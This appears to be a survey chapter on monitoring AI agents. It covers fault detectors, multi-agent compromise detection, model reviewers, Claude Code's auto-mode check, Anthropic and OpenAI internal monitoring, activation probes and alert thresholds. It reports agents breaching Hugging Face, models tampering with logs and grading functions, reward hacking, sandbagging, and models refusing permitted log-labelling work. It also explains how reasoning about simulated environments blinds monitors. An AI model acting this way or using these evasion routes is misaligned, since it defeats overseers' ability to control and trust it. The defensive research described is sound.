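TrajBench contains 63,484 runs from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks, and pairs each faulty run with its correct original. Human reviewers checked 500 of the runs and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

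To build the detector, TrajAD, the researchers further trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, on these runs. TrajAD takes a run as text and outputs a verdict and, for a faulty run, the number of the first bad step. In the proposed design, it checks the run at fixed intervals. If it finds a fault at step 6, for example, the software stops the agent, restores the state after step 5 and lets the agent try again from there.

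Rolling back works only where the software can undo the agent's actions. The software can restore a draft payment or a file from a saved copy, but it can't recall an email sent to a supplier. With a check every five steps, a fault at step 6 might go unnoticed until step 10, after four more actions. Liu and colleagues measured detection and localisation, but not how often agents recovered after a rollback.

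The researchers compared TrajAD with general-purpose models that had not been trained on the task. The F1 here is the average of the scores for faulty runs and good runs. A fault counted as correctly located only if the model gave the exact step number and a description at least loosely similar to the true one. The researchers added the description requirement because models often gave the right step without identifying the fault.

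| Model | Recall | F1 | Faults correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The training clearly helped, since TrajAD is Qwen3-4B with that training added. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors regardless of their size, but the largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, so their results don't support a conclusion about the larger models that leading developers sell.

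Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical tasks out of TrajAD's training data and then tested it on them. F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it reached with those tasks included. Localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%, so finding the exact faulty step depends more on familiarity with the kind of task than detecting a fault does. The faults in these tasks were planted by the same method as those in the training data, so the experiment tests transfer to new tasks but not to new kinds of fault.

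### Groups of agents

Some operators split a job among several agents that send each other messages. One might read invoices, another match them with purchase orders, and a third draft the payments. If the first passes on a false account number, the other two can do their work correctly and still prepare a fraudulent payment.

Several detectors represent a group of agents as a graph, where each point is an agent and each arrow is a channel that carries messages from one agent to another. *G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a detector that learns from graphs in which researchers have labelled the compromised agents. *SentinelAgent* (2025) instead proposes using a language model to inspect individual agents and messages, as well as whole paths through the graph. In *BlindGuard* (2025), Miao, Liu and colleagues aimed to build a detector that needs no examples of attacks.

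BlindGuard turns each agent's latest response into an embedding. A small neural network then combines the agent's own embedding, an average for the agents that send it messages, and the average for the whole group into a single list of numbers, z. The group average helps when several compromised agents support each other, because an agent can agree with its neighbours and still differ from the rest of the group.

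The training data contain only normal conversations, so Miao and colleagues create artificial anomalies by adding noise to some of the embeddings:

x′ = x + α · ‖x‖ · u

Here x is the agent's embedding, ‖x‖ is its length, u is a random direction and α sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to place normal agents close together and the distorted ones far from them. In use, each agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all N agents in the group:

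s(i) = −(1/N) · Σ sim(z_i, z_j)

Suppose one agent in a group of ten is compromised. The nine normal agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the compromised one, and each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself. A normal agent scores −(1 + 8 × 0.9 + 0.1)/10 = −0.83, and the compromised agent scores −(1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = −0.19. Because the compromised agent's score is much higher, BlindGuard flags it and cuts its links in both directions, so the others don't read its messages in the next round.

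The method assumes that most agents in the group are honest. If six of the ten agents were compromised and gave similar answers, they would score −0.59 and the four honest agents would score −0.43, so BlindGuard would cut off the honest agents first.

Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard in simulations with four arrangements of agents and several kinds of attack. On the same ranking measure that Zavrak used, BlindGuard scored between 0.60 and 0.94, and G-Safeguard, which uses labelled examples, scored between 0.94 and 1.00. BlindGuard did better when they trained both detectors on planted instructions and tested them on false entries in the agents' memories, scoring 0.73 to 0.79 compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for G-Safeguard.

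In every simulation, exactly three agents were compromised and BlindGuard flagged exactly three. In a group with no compromised agents, the same procedure would still cut off three. An operator would need a threshold instead of a fixed number, and these tests don't show how well one would work.

Using one embedding per response also brings back the averaging problem, because a few harmful words can disappear in a long, ordinary message. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added an embedding for each word or part of a word. Its detector scored 0.87 to 0.996 on the same kinds of attack. It can also highlight the words that raised the score, such as "find the personal details", although it sometimes highlights punctuation.

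### What manufactured faults leave out

Planting faults is popular because researchers know which faults they planted and so already have the labels. *Aegis* (2025) starts from successful runs and alters either what an agent reads or what it produces. *AgenTracer* (2025) combines planted faults with real failed runs, in which a model looks for the decisive error by correcting steps. In both, as in TrajBench, the researchers get thousands of examples without paying people to read long records.

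Editing can leave traces, though, and a detector may learn those instead of the fault. In TrajBench, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, while the good runs kept their original text. A detector could therefore use a change in writing style to identify a faulty run and locate where the fault begins. Human reviewers checked that the labels were right, but that would not expose this shortcut.

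*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for planted faults to count as evidence. The fault must match a documented kind of failure, a simple check for traces of editing must not find it, altered and clean runs must otherwise look alike, the labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Neither of the paper's own two sets of planted faults met all five conditions. In one set, a check for traces of editing alone found every fault. The other set lacked human confirmation, and there was too little evidence that it met the first three conditions.

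Run length can be another shortcut. In 376 recorded runs by coding agents, Zhao and colleagues found that failed runs tended to be shorter than successful ones. Information about how the steps depended on each other seemed to improve detection by 0.147 on the ranking measure, but the gain vanished when they adjusted for length more flexibly. In Advani's data, the planted faults add steps, so the altered runs are usually longer than the originals. A comparison with a detector that only counts steps would show how much of Trajectory Guard's score is due to run length.

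Planted faults may also differ in kind from real ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classified the errors in real failed runs. In the largest group, 42%, the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, the agent made something up, for example by claiming a check it had never performed or by giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, after which the tool reported success. Most of these runs would contain no strange tool and no error message.

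*DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults with ten real incidents in data-processing systems. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no visible error, and the two sets had no category of fault in common. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how common each kind of fault is, but the lack of overlap is still a reason for caution about training on planted faults alone.

Omissions are especially hard to detect. If the invoice agent skips the comparison with the purchase order, every remaining step also appears in good runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, so detectors that look for loops or odd patterns have little to detect.

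TrajBench also has no category for an agent that completes its task by exceeding its permissions. The closest category is an agent that invents a plan when it should report that the task is impossible. An agent that gets around a restriction may have a plan that works, with steps that all serve the task and follow a sensible order. Both of Trajectory Guard's losses could be low for such a run.

### Tests on real failures

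In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested 25 detectors on errors that agents had made themselves rather than planted ones. Groups of agents played an artificial escape-room game in which they found clues, solved mathematics or programming problems and adjusted instruments. Each step had a known correct answer, so software could label 17,180 steps automatically. About a fifth of those steps were wrong.

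BlindGuard scored 0.415 on the ranking measure, worse than random guessing, while the best detector trained only on normal steps scored 0.70. Miao and colleagues designed BlindGuard for a slightly different task, detecting compromised agents. The agents in the game also had different roles, so a response that differed from the group average was often normal.

Detectors trained on labelled errors did much better. G-Safeguard reached 0.83, and XGBoost, a general-purpose method based on decision trees, reached 0.88. These scores may be somewhat inflated, as with Zavrak's random split, because steps from the same run could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, the gap suggests that examples of real errors help detectors more than a sophisticated design does, which is one reason to train them on real incidents.

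The first mistake in a chain was among the hardest to catch. The detectors' average recall was 29% for first mistakes and 47% for mistakes in the middle of a chain. This is a problem for any system that relies on rolling back, because it must find the first mistake.

Larger language models locate real errors better than the small models that Liu and colleagues compared, but they still miss many. Zhao and colleagues gave models 126 real failed runs from Who&When and asked which step was decisive. GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 45% of cases, compared with 12% for random choice. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%. TrajAD's 54% on planted faults is not directly comparable with these results because the tasks differ, and Liu and colleagues did not test TrajAD on real failures.

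A monitor's alert threshold can fail on runs from a new project even when its ranking of those runs is still useful. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor that, in its sample runs, raised an alarm one step after planted faults such as loops and corrupted context. On 1,882 runs from another project, it still ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, with a score of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging 5% of runs at random. There was also little time to act, since 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first fault.

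## Language models that review agents' actions

A statistical detector may miss an agent that exceeds its permissions if every step suits the task and the steps follow a sensible order. A model reviewer is a language model that reads the agent's record and judges whether the behaviour is acceptable. Because it can also read instructions, its operator can tell it what the agent is not allowed to do.

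### What a reviewer is given

The operator puts the record and anything else the reviewer needs into a prompt. For the invoice agent, the prompt might contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Process this morning's invoices |
| Permitted scope | The agent may read the invoice mailbox and draft payments. It must take account numbers from the supplier file. |
| Actions | The tool calls in order, with their arguments and sometimes their results |
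| Written reasoning (optional) | "I can't open the supplier file, so I'll look for the account number elsewhere" |
| Question | Did the agent leave its scope or try to get round a restriction? Give a score from 0 to 10, the step and a reason. |

The reviewing model's output might include a score of 8, a reference to step 14 and an explanation that the agent copied an account number from an old email. A table of transition probabilities would show only a mailbox search followed by a payment draft, and both actions are routine.

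A model that reviews an agent's actions relies heavily on the statement of what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company wants from outside organisations that test its unreleased Claude models with weaker safeguards against hacking. They should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, using a model or a set of rules that has the scope of the exercise. If the agent leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

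OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has its monitors look for general signs of trouble, including deception, cheating, copying data out, bypassing safeguards and sabotage. A general list covers thousands of different tasks, so nobody has to write a scope for each. But it doesn't include rules specific to one agent, such as where a particular company's invoice agent must get its account numbers.

### How reviewers compare with statistical detectors

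| | Statistical detector | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low enough to score every run | Rises with the length of the record, because the model has to read it |
| Speed | Milliseconds | About half a second or more |
| Explanation | A number, perhaps with the most unusual step | A reason in words, which may be wrong |
| Context | Only the features that the operator chose in advance | The task, the rules and the content of documents |
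| History | Weeks of normal runs or a large training set | None |

The cost is small for a morning's invoices but can be very high for long runs by many agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently and faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It delegated much of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on them, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

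METR also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model it used, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" in the transcript. If an invoice agent described a payment as urgent and already approved, such a reviewer might accept that description without questioning it.

Hall and Thompson tested several reviewers on transcripts that people at METR had labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. They also caught around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. Every reviewer flagged one run in which OpenAI's o3 model altered the function that graded its answer instead of solving the programming problem it was given.

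The sandbagging figure should be read with some caution because, in most of those runs, researchers had told a model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. These cases therefore resemble the planted faults used to train other detectors. Hall and Thompson also found that trying harder to catch every case left them with more false alarms to sort through. They concluded that the reviewers they tested are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable where an operator has to catch nearly all of it.

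Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked. An operator should still check that its reviewer model will do the task, particularly when the logs describe hacking.

### Google's three layers

A language model takes more compute to run than a statistical detector, so an operator can use the detector to choose what the model reviews. Google Cloud's Agent Anomaly Detection service does this in three layers. The first runs statistical methods and lightweight machine-learning models over all the traffic and picks out unusual sessions. In the second, a language model reads the logs of those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it. The third examines individual tool calls, with their parameters and the state of the run at that point.

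Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the number of calls is unusual enough for a statistical model to detect. Only a reviewer that can read the user's request can decide whether it justifies the calls.

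The service looks for five categories of threat. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Unsafe combinations of tools, altered parameters, planted instructions | Text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to change the payee |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Actions under authority that the agent should not have | The agent accepts a forged message as an order from the finance director |
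| Cascading failures | Faults that spread, endless loops, repeated retries | The accounting system responds slowly, and the agent submits the same draft 400 times |
| Rogue agents | Abandoning the assigned role, bypassing safeguards, departing from instructions | The agent starts to negotiate prices with suppliers |
| Resource exhaustion | Excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity | The agent rereads the whole mailbox for every invoice |

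Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation of what triggered it and recommended actions. Google is also developing a way for operators to describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the resulting detectors on past traffic. The accounts office could then ask for an alert whenever a draft contains an account number that isn't in the supplier file.

The service runs separately from the agent and reads its logs, so it doesn't delay the agent or block its actions. If the agent emails the supplier list to an outsider, the message may arrive before the service reports the finding.

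Layering saves money but limits recall, because a session that the first layer does not flag never reaches the language model. A single payment to the wrong account, for example, might well be missed this way. Suppose the first layer flags 80% of bad sessions and the language model recognises 90% of those. The system then catches 72% of bad sessions (0.8 × 0.9). Layering also reduces false alarms. If the first layer flags 5% of harmless sessions and the language model clears nine-tenths of those, only 0.5% of harmless sessions are still flagged.

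The service also needs the full text of prompts and responses, which is a larger and more sensitive record than the names and sizes used in a simple baseline. In September 2026 it was still in private preview and covered only agents that ran on Google's platform and used Google's development kit.

### After-the-fact review and live blocking

Google's service is a form of after-the-fact review, which checks a record of actions after they happen. Live blocking checks actions before the software carries them out and stops those it flags.

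A model that reviews actions after the fact has more time and more evidence than one that checks them live. From a full afternoon's record, it can recognise nine payment drafts of $4,900 as one large payment split into parts, while a live check of the first draft would have no grounds for flagging it. But a later review cannot prevent the actions it examines, so the operator must be able to undo the damage.

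Live checks also slow the agent down. At the speed of the language models Advani timed, checking every step of a 200-step run would add about two to three minutes. False alarms are also more disruptive in live checks, because they stop legitimate work instead of adding an entry to an analyst's list.

An operator can limit both drawbacks by running live checks only on actions that are dangerous or hard to undo. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines only the tool calls that need elevated permissions. The second model blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them.

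### The auto-mode check in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who have to click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can turn off the requests, which is usually unsafe, or confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), which needs new settings for each new capability. Auto mode instead uses an automated check to decide which actions can go ahead.

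The check has two stages. InfoQ (2026) describes a fast filter that lets safe tool calls through and passes uncertain or risky ones to a deeper analysis. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the filter produces only a single token and tends to block too much. The second stage reasons about the action before answering, so it can clear many of the filter's false alarms.

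BestHub also gives the results of three tests:

| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real requests inside Anthropic | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 actions by overeager agents | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for agents that overstep their limits to finish a task, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% rate of blocking harmless actions is low for a single action but adds up over many. If it applied independently to each of 200 tool calls, 55% of such runs would have at least one harmless action blocked. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the system eventually asks the user.

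The check receives the user's messages and the tool call, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get an action approved. In an accounts office, the check would never read the invoice, so instructions hidden there could not influence it. But it also could not detect that the invoice is for $1,840 and the draft is for $18,400.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the check may allow a risky action when the user's intention is ambiguous or when it lacks information about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic therefore continued to recommend isolated environments. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, after further tests by its own staff and outsiders. Enterprise customers still had to switch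 it on themselves.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic also monitors the agents its own employees use. It reviews the records of internal coding agents after the fact, and in August 2026 it extended this review to most other internal uses of its most advanced models. It also puts the most autonomous agents in sandboxes or behind auto-mode checks.

Anthropic's evaluations had less protection. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic added a live classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

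Ending the task is a stronger response than auto mode's, because an agent that can continue after a block may find another route to the same result. A false alarm from the classifier loses the whole run, but researchers can repeat an evaluation more easily than a customer can redo a day's work.

Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. Anthropic found that people checking its training tasks had sometimes dismissed automated flags as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for longer than necessary. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

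### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI's system for monitoring internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that the system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to analyse tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company later paused access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access to a limited group.

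After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluations of its leading models. It aims eventually to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also set deadlines for the people who receive the alerts:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour of the day or night. The people on duty can end the experiment.
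- If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a paged alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The rule for pausing matters most when an alert is ambiguous. Without it, an engineer paged at three in the morning might leave the run going until colleagues arrive. Even with these deadlines, if the notification and the decision each take the full half hour, an agent that takes eight actions a minute will take 480 before anyone stops it. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers a page. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

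OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers. These are, in order, probes that read the model's internal activity, a model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic to see what the monitors find.

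### Whether to show the reviewer the agent's reasoning

OpenAI's monitors read the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic withholds it from the auto-mode check, yet asks outside evaluators to monitor it.

The argument for showing the reviewing model the agent's reasoning is that the same action can have different purposes. The invoice agent may open an old email to confirm a purchase order or to find an account number that it could not get from the supplier file, and its reasoning often shows which.

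Agents can also describe their misconduct openly. OpenAI found that models involved in the July incident had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, for example by tampering with their message logs. The models were "highly explicit" about these attempts in their reasoning. Likewise, the o3 model that altered its grading function wrote that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct.

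However, a sincere agent can still mislead a reviewer. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions described their environment as simulated. According to Anthropic's preliminary analysis, when the models found evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. A reviewer that read their reasoning might have accepted that interpretation, especially if it tended to adopt the agent's perspective, as METR's reviewer did. A reviewer that saw only their actions would have had to work out for itself whether the systems were real.

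Another objection is that penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to stop writing such things down while behaving as before. For this reason, Anthropic tries to keep written reasoning out of its training signal, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally included the reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It later built a live classifier for training tasks and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

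This objection applies to training on a model's reasoning, so an operator that only uses a finished model can read the reasoning without creating that pressure. Developers have more difficulty separating reading the reasoning from training on it. If they change the training whenever a monitor finds something suspicious in the reasoning, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning only appears harmless.

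A reviewer could instead judge the actions first, without seeing the agent's reasoning, and then read the reasoning only to look for further grounds for suspicion. The agent could then never lower its suspicion score by explaining itself. This would stop excuses from working, but it would also discount honest explanations, so people would have to clear more false alarms themselves.

### Monitors that read internal activity

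Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. There are already signs of this. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

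Developers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The simplest way is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. A common form is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and p is the estimated probability of, say, cheating. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1, then w·h + b is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p is 0.73. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds very little work. This makes it practical to check every token the model produces, as OpenAI's probes do.

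*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect the signal in real time. An operator would still need to know whether the probes catch runs that a reviewer reading the text would miss, or only catch the same runs more cheaply.

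Probes detect only the behaviour that their builders labelled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more open-ended method that translates activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Trajectory Guard's autoencoder uses the same principle, with 128 numbers in place of a description.

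Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and a reviewer of its written reasoning would have had no direct evidence of that belief. The method's training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, so a well-written description can be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

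In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is detecting misconduct that a model does not put into words. Because written reasoning may become less informative, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Most companies that deploy agents cannot use such monitors, because a company that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations. It can run such monitors itself only if it switches to a model whose weights can be downloaded.

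## Choosing alert thresholds when real incidents are rare

Statistical detectors, model reviewers and probes can all give a run a score. The operator must then choose an alert threshold, the score above which the system alerts a person or blocks the agent. This is difficult because harmful runs are rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### From recall to precision

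*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem using a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

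Axelsson applied the same reasoning to intrusion alarms, and it carries over directly to agents. Let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Among N runs, bN are bad and the detector flags bRN of them. The other (1 − b)N runs are harmless, and it flags (1 − b)FN of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

P = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

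Suppose a large operator handles a million runs a day, of which ten are bad. Its detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real incidents, so precision is about 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise it only to 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8%. Axelsson also concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In his example, two in 100,000 events were intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a detector needed a false positive rate of 0.001% to reach 66% precision, and the anomaly detectors he reviewed had rates at least ten times as high.

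Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The detector in the table classifies 99.9% of runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% correctly.

The number of false alerts also depends on whether the detector scores runs or individual tool calls. If each of the million runs contains 200 tool calls and the detector scores every call separately, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 200,000 false alerts a day. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to tool calls or runs.

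### Why balanced test sets mislead

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of good and bad runs. On 1,000 of each, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate raises 900 true alerts and 100 false ones, so its precision is 90%. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, its precision is about 0.09%, or one true alert in every 1,100 or so.

Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set with equal numbers of good and faulty runs. On the synthetic test data, the detector reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, and flagged about 5% of the good runs. If one run in 10,000 were bad, its precision at that threshold would be about 0.2%. To use the detector at that rate, an operator would have to raise the threshold a long way and accept lower recall.

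### Adding a second stage

Operators can remove many false alerts by passing flagged runs to a slower, more careful check, as layered products do. Suppose a model reviewer reads the 1,009 runs the detector flags each day, and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector and model reviewer | 8.55 | 10 | 46% |

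At five minutes per alert, analysts would need 84 hours a day to check the detector's alerts, but only about an hour and a half to check those the model reviewer passes on. With the reviewer, the system catches 8.55 of the ten bad runs on average, down from nine without it.

Anthropic has measured this trade-off in the auto-mode check for Claude Code. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls by employees. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true alarms, which is worse on both counts than the invented example. On artificial attempts to leak data, it kept 96% of the true alarms.

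In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

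### When both stages have the same blind spot

The figures of 46% and 8.55 are based on the assumption that the two stages err independently, meaning that the model reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a run the detector misjudged than any other run. Operators often make the same assumption when they measure each stage on a separate test set and multiply the results.

It is least likely to hold for false alarms. The harmless runs that reach the model reviewer are unusual, such as the yearly insurance payment, and may look suspicious to any detector. If the model reviewer keeps 20% of these runs instead of 1%, 200 false alerts remain each day and precision falls to 4%.

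Some overlap in the bad runs that the two stages miss does no harm. A run reaches an analyst only if both stages flag it, so if the model reviewer missed only runs that the detector had already missed, the system would catch nine of the ten bad runs instead of 8.55. The danger is a kind of misconduct that gets past both stages and was absent from the tests. Suppose that in four of the ten bad runs, the agent argues persuasively in its written reasoning that its surroundings are simulated. If each stage reads that reasoning and catches only 10% of such runs, the system catches 6 × 0.855 + 4 × 0.01, or about 5.2 of the ten.

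Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind when it tested its after-the-fact monitoring, which also has two stages, on the record of a 2026 incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only around 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

If either stage could raise an alert on its own, a stage that judged only the actions would catch some of these runs, but many of the false alarms would return. The gain in recall would also depend on how independent the two stages' errors were. Two detectors that miss 10% and 5% of bad runs would together miss 0.5% if their errors were independent, but 5% if the weaker one also missed every run that the better one missed.

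### Weighing missed incidents against false alarms

To compare thresholds, an operator can estimate the daily cost of the errors that each one produces:

Cost = N × [b(1 − R) × C_miss + (1 − b)F × C_false]

C_miss is the cost of a missed incident and C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The table shows three possible thresholds for the operator with a million runs a day. The figures are illustrative, and each false alarm costs $20 in analyst time.

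| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Daily cost if a miss costs $5,000 | If it costs $50,000 | If it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | $202,500 | $225,000 | **$700,000** |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | $25,000 | **$70,000** | $1,020,000 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | **$17,000** | $152,000 | $3,002,000 |

Each threshold is cheapest at one of the three incident costs. The medium threshold is cheapest when a missed incident costs between $9,000 and $360,000, so a rough estimate of that cost is often enough to choose a threshold. If each missed incident costs $50,000, the operator is right to accept precision of 0.9%, because analysts spend about $20,000 of their time to catch nine incidents that would have cost $450,000 in total. An operator can also set different thresholds for different actions, such as a low one for payments to new recipients and a high one for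 reading files.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what the system does after an alert. In auto mode, a wrongly blocked action usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another approach. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm that ended the session would be much more disruptive.

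The type of work also affects the false positive rate. Anthropic does not use the auto-mode classifier or its released models' hacking classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations, because the classifiers would flag too much. These evaluations instruct the model to attack a test system, which is the behaviour the hacking classifiers are designed to block.

Another option is to delay the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) argues that acting on every alarm is costly while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting for a second alert helps because each alert multiplies the odds that a run is bad by R/F, which is 900 in the example. One alert raises the probability from 0.001% to 0.9%, and a second, independent alert raises it to 89%. But the alerts are not independent if the same harmless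 oddity triggered both, and the agent keeps acting while the operator waits.

### Calibrating the threshold

An operator sets the alert threshold by scoring harmless runs that it kept out of the detector's training data. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, it chooses the score that one in a thousand of these runs exceeds. Axelsson describes a 1999 study by Warrender and colleagues that measured false alarms in a similar way, using system calls recorded mostly from computers in everyday use.

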